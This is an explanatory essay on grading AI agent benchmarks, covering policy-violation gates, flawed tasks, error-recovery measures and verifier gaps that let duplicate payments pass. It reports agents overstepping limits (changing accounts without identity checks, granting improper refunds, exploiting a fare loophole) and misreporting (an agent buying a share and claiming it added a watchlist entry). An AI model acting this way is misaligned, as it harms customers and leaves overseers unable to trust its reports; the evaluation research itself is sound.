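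Restoring the seven mistaken rejections would hardly change the result. Each model made 200 airline runs (50 tasks, four times each), so the gated rates would rise from 44% to 45% for GPT-5, from 30% to 31% for Kimi and from 9% to 10–11% for Mistral.

But all three checks start from violations that the judge had reported, so they don't measure how many it missed, and the true f could be higher. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, and the checks would not have revealed a tendency to overlook its own violations.

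The human reading was not entirely consistent either. In two of the detailed cases, both from the same task, a customer asks to add travel insurance to an existing booking. When GPT-5 replied that this was impossible, Cao and colleagues counted the answer as correct. When Mistral said that customers can only buy insurance at the time of booking, they listed it as an invented policy. Both runs had other violations, so the difference did not affect either verdict, but it shows that a condition like "accurate about the policy" is hard to apply consistently. The simulated customer also caused some errors. In 4 of the 14 Mistral runs where words and actions did not match, the cause was the signal that ends the conversation.

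### Which violations should fail a run

*Willful Disobedience* found violations in 48 of 58 perfect Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, which implies an f of 0.83 under a rule that allows no violations. This is higher than any figure in the table above, but the violations were mostly milder.

The study's tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check each run against them. In one airline run, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the order of its steps. The customer in that run had seven bookings, some on the same day, and asked Claude to cancel two. Claude cancelled the right ones and got full marks from τ²-bench, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. AgentPex flagged four subjective or overly polite remarks, including one that the itinerary now made more sense, and four messages that combined text with a tool call. It also flagged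 Claude's failure to look up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. This last criticism has some merit, since a tool can fail silently, but an airline probably wouldn't care about the others.

With so many rules, a high f is almost inevitable. An agent that independently broke each of 104 rules in only 1% of its runs would break at least one in about 65% of runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴). Real rules overlap, so this figure is only illustrative, but f depends heavily on the number of rules. Overlap also distorts AgentPex's scores, because the same rule can appear on both lists and lower the agent's score twice.

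Averaging doesn't solve the problem. On the rules about the order of steps, o4-mini scored 81 out of 100, GPT-4.1 scored 64 and Claude 59, so a company choosing by that score would pick o4-mini. But o4-mini was the only one of the three to create a security problem by changing customers' accounts without first verifying who they were, which it did seven times. Claude scored low in large part because it often writes to the customer while calling a tool.

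Unlike Cao and colleagues, AgentPex distinguishes between a forbidden step that the agent completed and one that the agent attempted and then corrected. It does this when it checks the order of steps. The count of 48 runs does not use this distinction and includes violations of any severity.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats all violations alike, and they suggest weighting them by risk. They rejected runs for violations as different as charging $209 after quoting $69 and failing to mention a possible cabin upgrade when telling a customer that basic economy tickets can't be changed.

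The case counts allow a rough calculation of how much the choice of conditions matters. On the airline tasks, a gate with only the first condition, that the agent's actions followed the policy, would have rejected 13 of GPT-5's 120 successes, 14 of Kimi's 96 and 23 of Mistral's 81.

| Airline tasks | f, all six conditions | f, actions only | Success rate, actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 54% |
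| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.38 | 0.15 | 41% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 29% |

The models stay in the same order, but each loses more than half of its rejections. This narrower gate would catch the $209 charge but miss the false Gold membership, which Cao and colleagues classed as a data error, so it is not obviously better. The type of violation is a poor guide to its harm, so an evaluator who wants to weight violations by risk has to look at the consequences in each case.

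The severity of failures also matters, because a company would rather have an agent whose failures cost it less. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the customer keeps pushing for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade roughly four times as often.

Reading conversations for rule violations also cannot replace checking the database, because some wrong database entries leave no sign in the conversation. *Willful Disobedience* tested whether AgentPex's score for what the agent writes could identify the runs that τ²-bench had marked as failed. When one failed and one successful run were picked at random, the failed run had the lower score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

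### Good work that fails

The database check also rejects runs that it should arguably accept. The best-known case is a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed. According to Anthropic, the model had served the customer better by using a loophole in the airline's policy. One such loophole is that customers can't change a basic economy ticket but can upgrade it to another cabin, after which it is no longer basic economy.

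Anthropic presents this as a case where the model's ability exceeded what the test could measure. That is fair from the customer's point of view, but an airline might disagree. It presumably sells basic economy tickets cheaply because they can't be changed, and it may not want its own agent to explain how to get around that restriction. A grader with a single target database can't determine whose interests should come first, and it fails any solution the task writers did not foresee.

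GPT-5 came close to failing in the same way. A simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, but the policy did not allow it. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel the ticket, change the date or add insurance, and then offered her a new booking for $186. She accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking, and the run passed. If it had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the database would have differed from the target and the run would have failed. Cao and colleagues think this was arguably the best customer service in the set, even though GPT-5 had at one point tried to transfer her to a human against her wishes.

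Faulty tasks cause more false fails. Kirgis and colleagues examined all 50 of the original airline tasks, using runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found errors in 25. In nine, the target conflicted with the policy, usually because it included a cancellation or a certificate that the policy didn't allow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the customer. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a flight that had already left or a cabin upgrade tool that changed only the price.

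Without those 25 tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The flawed tasks were half of the total, so their average must have been about 1.6%, meaning that agents almost never passed one of them five times in a row.

Kirgis and colleagues removed the flawed tasks instead of repairing and re-grading them. Nobody knows how the agents would have done on corrected versions, so we can't take 40% as their true score. The search for flawed tasks began with those that nearly every agent failed, and the language models that helped with it looked only at failed runs. This is a good way to find false fails, but it can't find false passes like the ones Cao and colleagues documented. Removing tasks with very low scores also raises the average whether or not the tasks are flawed.

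An independent audit supports the finding that about half the tasks were flawed. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had already reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24. They agreed with the Princeton reviewers on 41 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Using written criteria, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including many that the human reviewers at Princeton considered sound.

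No agent can pass both kinds of grading on the nine tasks whose targets conflict with the policy, because matching the target database means breaking the policy, which fails the gate. If all nine were still in a benchmark of 50 tasks, no agent could score above 82% under the combined rule. Cao and colleagues probably used revised tasks, so this limit may not apply to their results, but they too found a few tasks with contradictory criteria.

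The maintainers have since fixed many of these problems. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* includes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them from Amazon's audit and some from Anthropic. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* simply keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks. Liu's re-grading of older airline runs showed that corrections can turn passes into failures as well as failures into passes, so airline scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable.

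## How often agents correct their own errors, and what a no-error rule would reject

Kimi's mistyped customer ID on the Atlanta task did not affect its grade. A stricter evaluator could reject any run that contains an error. The resulting drop in the success rate would depend on how many successful runs contain errors, which few benchmarks record.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 saved runs of agents using desktop software and websites. They found 1,403 errors and concluded that the agents had repaired 725 of them without help. They were studying when an outside system should step in, but their dataset, ReInBench, published in October 2026, is also useful for grading.

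### How ReInBench labels errors

The 986 desktop runs come from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks such as editing documents and spreadsheets. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. In the other 273 runs, an agent built on GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites. Newer models have since replaced all four.

An error, in ReInBench, is an incorrect state that may lead to failure. Examples are a misread requirement, a wrong tool call, and a repeated action that stalls progress. For each error, the annotators looked for three moments:

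- Onset is the step where the error first occurs.
- Recognition is the first step where the agent admits the mistake or visibly acts to correct it.
- Recovery is the first step where the observed state meets a written criterion for the error, or the obstacle it created, being gone.

In one run, an agent looking for a flight selects the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field. It types "SEA" there at step 4, notices the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8.

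Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered even if the agent never acknowledges it. For example, an agent may keep switching between two product pages when it already knows that one product is over budget and the other meets every requirement. If it eventually picks the right one, they count the error as recovered. They also accept a valid alternative route. If an agent repairs an error and then makes it again, that is a new error, but several failed attempts at one repair count as a single error.

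Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3 Flash, labelled the runs independently. A program checked the step numbers, another model reviewed the evidence, and three graduate students then checked every label by hand. Where the two models disagreed, the students reread the whole run and decided the labels together. The process was careful, but the students could see the models' labels while judging, which may have swayed them. They could also easily have missed an error that both models missed. Duan and colleagues don't report how often the students agreed before discussing a case.

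### Recovery rates and speed

Agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 on web tasks (32.8%). The web runs used a different model and scaffold, and their recordings contain no screenshots, so a successful repair is harder to confirm. The lower rate therefore doesn't establish that errors are harder to repair on websites.

The median time from the onset of an error to recovery was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest repairs took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents that visibly noticed an error usually did so after about one step, but the time they then took to fix it varied much more.

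These medians describe only the errors that agents fixed, and the errors they didn't fix can be much harder to notice. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed runs on long desktop tasks and traced each failure to the earliest decisive error that the agent never undid. The median error stayed hidden for 17 steps, and 60% became visible only at the final step. Mis-clicks and typos caused only 19% of these failures. Most of the rest began with a misread screen, a bad plan or a mistaken belief that the task was complete, none of which produces an error message.

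The three desktop models in ReInBench differed in how many errors they made as well as in how many they repaired.

| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired the largest share of its errors, but Kimi left slightly fewer unrepaired because it made fewer errors overall. Recovery rates don't measure how well an agent avoids errors.

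The models also made their errors on different tasks. On tasks where all three made at least one error, the recovery rates were 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi. Kimi's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrinks from 15 points to 9 on these shared tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stays about 20 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 52.9% of the shared tasks where at least one model repaired all its errors, only one model did so.

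### What a no-error rule would reject

Of the 1,259 runs, 727 contained at least one error. Duan and colleagues report how often these runs completed the task:

| Errors repaired | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

They don't give the size of each group, but it is possible to estimate it from two other figures. The average share of errors repaired was 71.9% in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Let A, S and N be the numbers of runs in which the agent repaired all, some and none of its errors, and assume that the runs in the middle group repaired half of theirs on average. Then

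A + S + N = 727

0.60A + 0.5 × 0.18S = 0.719 × (0.60A + 0.18S + 0.206N)

0.40A + 0.5 × 0.82S = 0.378 × (0.40A + 0.82S + 0.794N)

The solution is about 290 runs in which the agent repaired every error, 150 in which it repaired some and 290 in which it repaired none. That implies roughly 260 successful runs with errors, and the agent had repaired every error in about 173 of them. Using 40% or 60% instead of the assumed half changes the total by only a few runs.

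A no-error rule would reject all of the estimated 260 successful runs that contained errors, which would lower the success rate by about 21 percentage points. The share of successes it would reject, f, also depends on how many of the 532 error-free runs succeeded, which Duan and colleagues don't report. If all of them did, f is 260 out of 792, or 0.33. If only three-quarters did, f is 0.39. So f is at least 0.33, provided the estimate of 260 is right.

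| Rule | Successes rejected | Fall in success rate | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unrepaired errors | about 85 | 7 points | at least 0.11 |
| No errors at all | about 260 | 21 points | at least 0.33 |

In about two-thirds of the runs that a no-error rule would reject, therefore, the agent corrected its own errors. The rule's effect would probably differ between models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made many more errors than the others, but there is no breakdown of successes by model.

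### Does repairing errors cause success?

About a fifth of the runs in which the agent repaired nothing still completed the task. This can happen because ReInBench counts errors that may lead to failure, and many of them don't. An agent can waste ten steps in a loop and still have enough left to finish, or get something wrong that the final check doesn't examine. In some runs, the recording may also lack evidence that a repair worked. Some successful runs leave lasting damage, which is why *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, scores correction, task success and protected data separately.

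Runs with every error repaired were about three times as likely to succeed as runs with none repaired, but this doesn't mean that repairing errors triples an agent's chances. Easy tasks probably produce errors that are easy to fix. A run with one error is also more likely to have every error repaired than a run with five, and it may have been going better anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made nearly half of the desktop errors and repaired the smallest share of its errors, but as an older model it may also fail more often for unrelated reasons. Part of the link is also true by definition, because a run can't succeed until the agent gets past any error that blocks the requested result.

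The "some" group is hard to interpret for similar reasons. These runs did no better than runs with no repairs, but that doesn't show that partial repair is useless. A run needs at least two errors to be in this group, and it must leave at least one unrepaired. A fair comparison would hold the model, the task and the number of errors fixed.

Experiments provide better evidence. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took tasks that EvoCUA-32B, an open computer-use model, had failed, restored the computer to an earlier state and let the agent continue. For the same small number of retries, returning to the step just before the error produced more successes than restarting the task, though the advantage shrank with more retries. So perfectly repairing an error does help, at least for this model.

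Agents' own repairs are far from perfect. When Bang and colleagues added a recovery procedure to four agents, the success rate on OSWorld rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B. These are averages of only two runs, and the changes are small compared with the variation between runs, so I would not rely on any single one. The failures suggest how a bad repair can hurt. One agent started scrolling for Times New Roman because it thought it had returned to an open font menu, but a terminal window was covering the screen.

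Training results also suggest that recovering from errors matters. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B on examples of agents recovering from errors, and its success rate on new tasks rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on a similar amount of error-free work raised the rate only to 13.8% and left the model's ability to recover unchanged. The recovery examples may have taught other useful things, but they probably wouldn't have helped so much if recovery didn't matter.

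### The recovery rate depends on the definition

ReInBench's overall recovery rate is 51.7%. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators found no point at which the agent recognized its error. Excluding those recoveries would lower the overall rate for the same runs to 39.4%, and the rate on web tasks from 32.8% to 21.9%.

*ReTerm*, also from October 2026, requires proof that the correction worked. It also counts errors differently, because a language model gives each run a single verdict in each of five categories (planning, tool use, implementation, verification and resource management). People then check the verdicts. If an agent repairs four planning errors but fails because of a fifth, the planning verdict is "unresolved". If the evidence is unclear, it is "uncertain". In every category except tool use, even the best version of the *ReTerm* agent recovered in at most 32% of cases.

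Under a rule that favours the agent, *ReTerm*'s judge may not mark an error as unresolved if the run passed the official test. *ReInBench* has successful runs with unrepaired errors, but *ReTerm*'s judge would have to call those errors recovered, uncertain or not errors at all. The rule is reasonable for explaining why runs fail, but it means the verdicts cannot be used to find successes that contain unrepaired errors.

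*GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on tasks rebuilt from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The paper considered only the first relevant error in each run. An agent counted as recovered if, within its next ten decisions, it completed the task or made two consecutive moves that showed renewed progress. Agents recovered from 179 of 565 errors (31.7%). The paper counted unclear cases, and runs that ended too soon to tell, as not recovered.

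This definition counts an agent as recovered once it gets going again. An agent that steers onto the verge and then rejoins the road has recovered, even if it didn't understand what went wrong. Later errors don't count, so an agent that recovers and then crashes a minute later still adds to the recovery rate. GPT-6 Astra recovered from 65.7% of its first errors and GPT-6.1 Sol from 49.3%, while the other four models recovered from between 21.6% and 25.6%.

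Hu and colleagues used the strictest criterion, requiring agents to complete the whole task. They restarted each agent from its own failed runs, 0 to 25 steps after the decisive error, and separately recorded whether it noticed that something was wrong.

| Model | Noticed an error | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 37.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.1% | 23.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.9% | 12.0% |
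| EvoCUA-32B | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 20.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19.8% | 0.4% |

These rates are much lower than ReInBench's, but this test included only runs that had already failed once. It therefore excluded any run in which an agent repaired an error and went on to succeed. GPT 5.5 failed only 27 runs to begin with, so its 21.7% measures how it handles its hardest mistakes.

Scoring the stages separately helps to explain the failures. EvoCUA-32B noticed an error almost as often as Kimi-K3 but completed the task far less often. Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of hints. For GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 together, the completion rate was 18.0% without a hint, 24.3% with a hint that the agent had made an error, and 36.8% with a hint that said where the error was. Finding the error was thus a large part of the problem, but the agents still failed most of the time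 when told its location.

Bang and colleagues use a definition that has nothing to do with finishing the task. An agent recovers if it puts the computer back into an earlier state. Comparing screenshots isn't enough to establish this, because a changed setting may not be visible. Their test therefore has several steps:

1. Take a successful run and repeat its actions several times, keeping the run only if it succeeds every time.
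2. Replay the run up to a chosen point, then push the agent off course.
3. Give the agent a limited number of steps, at most ten, to recover.
4. Replay the rest of the original actions. The agent has recovered if they complete the task and the screen had also returned to its earlier appearance.

EvoCUA-32B restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time when left to continue as usual. Explicitly asking agents to go back and showing them the target raised recovery by an average of about 18 percentage points across the models and both operating systems. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have a recovery ability that they don't use. That is partly right, but their definition can undercount recoveries by agents that haven't been asked to go back. If an agent continues from the wrong state and finds another way to finish, that would count as a recovery in ReInBench but might not in this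 test.

| Source | Errors counted | What recovery means | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | All errors found | The error or obstacle is gone before the run ends | 51.7% |
| The same, with recognition required | All errors found | As above, and the agent visibly noticed | 39.4% |
| *ReTerm* | One verdict per category per run | A correction, with later evidence that it worked | At most 32% in four of five categories |
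| Chen and colleagues | The first error in each run | Progress or completion within ten decisions | 31.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | The decisive error in a failed run | The whole task is complete | 4.5% |

The tasks and models also differ, so the definition doesn't explain the whole spread. But a recovery rate is close to meaningless without a definition.

### Should a grader penalize repaired errors?

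Letta (2025), a company that makes software for building agents, introduced a recovery benchmark and argued that even the best models will inevitably make errors on long tasks. Benchmarks usually start agents in a fresh environment, but real coding agents often work among the leftovers of earlier attempts. On this view, recovery is part of the job, and a grader that fails every run that contains an error gives no credit for a skill users need.

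A no-error rule also rejects more runs as tasks get longer. An agent with a 1% chance of an error at each step will get through 20 steps without one about 82% of the time, but through 200 steps only about 13% of the time. The rule would reject the other 87% of the 200-step runs even if the agent quickly corrected every error.

*LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for robots, sensibly separates runs that succeed cleanly from runs where the robot repairs an error during its first attempt, then adds the two together for its main score. Readers who want to count only clean runs can use the figure for those alone.

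Giving extra credit for repairs is a worse idea. *SEA-Eval* (2026) records how often an agent corrects itself within a task and treats this as a sign of resilience. That measure would rank Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the most resilient of ReInBench's desktop models, but it made the most repairs per run (0.88, compared with 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.48 for Kimi) because it made the most mistakes. *VABench* (2026), which tests spatial skills, avoids part of this problem by leaving error-free runs out of its recovery scores. It also credits a well-aimed second attempt that fails, which is useful for diagnosis but shouldn't count towards a success rate.

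One reason to penalize repaired errors is that a long repair, such as one that takes 78 steps, adds expense and delay. Another is that agents sometimes repeat the types of error they have repaired. ReInBench contains 200 pairs of errors in which an agent repaired one and later made another of the same type in the same run. Agents repaired 76.0% of these later errors, compared with 47.5% when the later error was of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. That may be true, but the agents hadn't learned enough to avoid the mistake, and an error that is easy to fix once is likely to be easy to fix again. A few runs with many repeated errors could also dominate the 76.0% figure, since five repaired errors of one type in a single run produce ten pairs.

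Errors also make success less dependable. If an agent had an independent 54.8% chance of repairing each error, the desktop average, it would repair both of two errors only 30% of the time and all of three 16% of the time. A run that passes after three repairs may therefore have passed partly by luck. This is a good reason to be wary of a single success, but running the task several times and reporting pass^k measures dependability directly.

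Risk is a stronger argument for a no-error rule, because a mistake that is harmless in a test environment may do damage in a real account, and some errors can't be undone. But an error count, like Cao and colleagues' gate, treats trivial and serious mistakes alike. Evaluators worried about risk would do better to list the dangerous actions and fail any run that contains one, as NFTBench does with forbidden approvals.

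*Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports a "Strict Success Rate" alongside the ordinary success rate. The strict rate requires the agent to complete the task without any execution errors. Some of the tests begin with an error that the testers planted. An agent can repair that error and still pass the strict rule if it makes no new ones, so the rule penalizes only the agent's own mistakes.

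Training methods offer a compromise that graders could borrow. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, penalize errors even in successful runs, but by different amounts. The model diagnoses its own run and has to quote the step where each error occurred. Each type of error has a price, which depends on how strongly it is associated with failure among attempts at the same task. The penalty for a run is

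penalty = λ × min(1, Σ wₖxₖ),

where xₖ is the number of errors of type k per step, wₖ is the price of that type and λ sets the overall strength. Zhu and colleagues cap the penalty below the difference in reward between success and failure, so a messy success still beats a tidy failure. A type of error that agents usually repair should have a low price, because it rarely leads to failure.

In their tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, this method scored 10.4 points higher than a standard method with the same starting point on household tasks of up to 30 steps, but 2.7 points lower on shorter question-answering tasks. Its main weakness for grading is that the penalty for an error depends on how well that error predicts failure on the test, so a dangerous error that the test doesn't detect would carry no penalty.

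*ReTerm* uses a simpler rule to select training examples. It keeps runs in which a stronger model repaired a failed attempt and passed the test, but discards those in which that model repeated the same failed action three or more times without learning anything or changing its approach. It also discards repairs that broke an explicit instruction in the task.

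## Successful runs that leave the error in place

An estimated 85 successful runs in ReInBench contained an error that the agent never repaired. Some were probably harmless detours, but an agent can finish a task and still leave a second payment in someone's account. In November 2026, Dokme, Avsian and Heck of the Georgia Institute of Technology released *SecondChance*, which scores the error and the task separately.

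### Restarting agents just after an error

Ten open-weight models first attempted 487 tasks from τ²-bench (telecom and banking only), BFCL's multi-turn conversations and AppWorld. They produced 4,568 usable runs. A program compared the changes in each run with the task's reference solution and flagged 1,886 possible errors, in successful runs as well as failed ones. Dokme and colleagues selected 129 by a fixed procedure that balanced the kinds of error and the sizes of the models. For each one, they saved a checkpoint, which is the conversation and the state of the system immediately after the error.

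Nobody planted these errors, and most gave no sign that anything was wrong. For example, when an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool reports success.

Other models then continued from the checkpoints, with one of four levels of help:

- Unaided: the model sees only the conversation so far.
- Notified: one added sentence says that an earlier action was a mistake.
- Located: the note also identifies the action.
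- Guided: the note explains what the action changed, how to undo it if a tested way exists, and when to involve the user.

Twelve models ran the 75 checkpoints from τ²-bench and BFCL, and ten of them also ran the 54 from AppWorld. Each model ran each of its checkpoints once at each of four levels of help, for a total of (12 × 75 + 10 × 54) × 4 = 5,760 runs. In most runs, the model had to deal with another model's mistakes.

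Before these runs, the team checked whether each error could be fixed. They carried out a working fix for 57, proved from the software's code that 15 could not be fixed, and could not determine whether the other 57 could be. They reviewed only 27 of the 129 errors individually. For the other 102, they relied on the program's comparison and a scan by an AI model, so a few of those may be valid alternatives to the reference solution.

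### What counts as a complete recovery

*SecondChance* scores several things separately:

- Correction: the effect of the error is gone when the run ends.
- Task success: the run passes the benchmark's own grader.
- Protected state: data that the agent was supposed to leave alone is intact.
- User's goal: the customer got what they asked for in the conversation.
- Policy compliance: the rules allowed every change the agent made.
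- Disclosure: the agent told the user about the error, before or after correcting it.
- Honesty: the agent never claimed to have done something it hadn't.

A run counts as a complete recovery only if it passes every check that applies. BFCL and AppWorld have no live user, so only the first three checks apply to their runs. τ²-bench runs must pass all seven. A separate durability score records whether a later action undid a correction.

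Programs check the first three items. For the τ²-bench conversations, a language model (Qwen3-235B) reviews the runs that pass those checks. Two authors independently answered the same questions about ten conversations and agreed with the model on all 60 answers, though ten conversations is a small sample.

### One wrong phone line under three rules

One of the telecom checkpoints comes just after an agent has switched on roaming for the wrong line. The table shows how five ways of continuing from there are graded. The third and fourth are recorded runs by GPT-6.1 Sol, and the others are invented. "Final state" is the telecom grader's usual check, which tests only whether the customer's phone works. Each rule to its right adds a condition.

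| What the agent does next | Final state | And corrected | And disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the customer's phone working but leaves roaming on for the other line | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Gets the phone working, switches off the other line's roaming and says nothing | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Does the same, then tells the customer (located, 14 model calls) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Explains the mistake and asks before undoing it (guided, 18 model calls) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
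| Switches off the other line's roaming but never gets the phone working | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the first run, whoever uses the other line could get an unexpected bill after a trip. Comparing the whole account with the expected one would have revealed the error.

### How much the success rate falls

The following table pools all models and levels of help. As before, f is the share of successes that the stricter rule rejects.

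| Benchmark | Runs | Task successes | Complete recoveries | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1,776 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| AppWorld | 2,152 | 84 | 44 | 0.48 |
| τ²-bench | 1,820 | 147 | 45 | 0.69 |

In BFCL, every run that passed the task had also repaired the error, as expected, since an unwanted change normally fails BFCL's end-of-turn state check. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained.

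τ²-bench has the highest f, partly because complete recovery requires more there. But leftover errors account for most of the drop. At least 89 of the 147 successes had no verified correction, although up to 35 of those may be runs whose correction the team could not confirm by replaying them.

All of these success rates are very low, and a test on 18 BFCL checkpoints suggests that this is largely because of the errors. Ten open models succeeded in 64 of 180 runs when they started those tasks afresh, in 3 when they continued from the error without help, and in 83 when the testers made the correction for them.

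The stricter rule also separates models that look equally good. On the 38 τ²-bench checkpoints, without help:

| Model | Task successes | Errors corrected | Complete recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17 | 0 | 0 |

A company looking only at task success would see almost no difference between these two models. These are single runs, but a gap of nine corrections to none is unlikely to be luck.

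An agent can also correct the error and still not fulfill the customer's original request. With guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 errors (26%), but it completed no recoveries because it didn't fulfill the original request in any of those ten runs. Grading only the corrections would rank it second of the twelve models, behind GPT-6.1 Sol.

On τ²-bench and BFCL combined, GPT-6.1 Sol had the best results, completing 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% with guidance. Without the 15 errors that no agent could have fixed, the figures would be 20% and 33%. On the 37 checkpoints with a known fix, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 54% with guidance.

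Telling a model that it had made an error, or even where, usually made little difference. In τ²-bench, the twelve models together corrected 9 errors unaided, 11 when notified, 14 when given the location and 54 with guidance, out of 455 runs at each level of help. GPT-6.1 Sol made all the corrections at the first three levels. In the hint experiment by Hu and colleagues, three strong models did benefit from knowing where the error was, so such hints seem to help only models that are already good enough to use them.

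### How AppWorld's tests pass leftover errors

AppWorld, whose nine apps hold data for about a hundred fictional people, passes a surprising number of these runs. The number is surprising because each task's tests also detect collateral damage, according to *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test automated workflows.

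Dokme and colleagues don't trace how the 40 runs got through. Richard Abrich's audit, *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, shows one way it can happen. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send a payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so that one coworker received two, and all four of the task's tests still passed:

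1. The tests confirm that only the expected tables in the database have changed.
2. They confirm that the agent didn't edit or delete any older requests.
3. They list the new requests by recipient and compare the list with the amounts owed.

The list has one entry per recipient, so the duplicate request overwrites the original and four requests look like three. No test counts the requests. The tests for a music task also miss duplicates, because they compare sets of songs and a set can't contain the same song twice.

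Abrich fixed the tests by adding one line to each set to count the new records. The amended tests rejected all six runs with duplicates and accepted all six correct ones.

AppWorld's tests are not lenient across the board. Abrich audited 16 kinds of task and found five in which repeating the last action added something to the database. The tests caught the repeat in three of them and missed it in two. They also rejected all 168 runs in which he had left out part of the work or entered a wrong value. (Abrich runs a company that makes software for checking automated actions, so he has some interest in finding gaps, but anyone can check this one by reading how the tests compare requests.)

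Duplicates probably explain some of the 40 runs, but not necessarily all. Others may have made a change that no test checks. For example, one of Abrich's archived runs queued the right songs but also started playing music, and it passed both the original tests and his amended ones. A few of the 40 "errors" may also have been acceptable changes that the screening mislabelled.

The 40 runs may come from only a handful of tasks. Without help, nine of the ten models had exactly one success each that left the error in place, which is what one or two lenient tasks would produce. All 84 successes also began from checkpoints chosen because they contained an error, so they don't show that about half of ordinary AppWorld successes leave an error in place.

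### Duplicate payments after a lost confirmation

Agents can repeat a payment because they don't know whether the first one went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation. In its main test, a service makes a change, such as charging for a subscription, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent sees an error instead.

They ran each task twice under the same settings, once with the fault and once without, and calculated

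conditional recovery rate = (runs that succeed with and without the fault) / (runs that succeed without it).

Two small Llama models succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 runs without the fault (83.5%). They also succeeded with the fault in 1,124 of those 2,406 cases, a conditional recovery rate of 46.7%. Dividing by all 2,880 would give 39.0%, but would include tasks the models couldn't do even without the fault. The overall rates in *SecondChance* don't exclude such tasks, so they partly measure how hard the tasks are.

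Sah and colleagues grade both the final state and a log of every change that took effect. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the final balance is right, but the log contains two charges, so the run would presumably fail. *SecondChance* could pass a similar repair, as long as the agent told the customer. The stricter rule makes sense for payments, since a second charge can overdraw an account before the refund arrives, but it would be excessive for a duplicated calendar entry.

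With the simplest recovery method, 53.3% of the faulted runs produced a duplicate. But this method resends a failed call up to three times, so the figure reflects a design choice as well as the models' judgment. The services matter even more. Sah and colleagues also tested two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, with a method that labels each request so that a service can recognize and ignore a repeat. The models recovered in 33.2% of cases when only some of the services supported this, and in 97.2% when all of them did.

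The timing of the fault also had a large effect. With simple retries, the same two models recovered 78.4% of the time if the fault came before the change took effect, and 21.5% if it came after. The test used only 12 tasks, so the exact numbers could easily differ on another set. Still, an evaluator who reports a recovery rate should describe the tools and the fault as well as the model.

### Errors that cannot be undone

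No model corrected any of the 15 errors in *SecondChance* that the team had proved unfixable. In one, a user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for that, so it placed an order for one share and told the user the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it, and its order counter only goes up, so the original records can't be restored.

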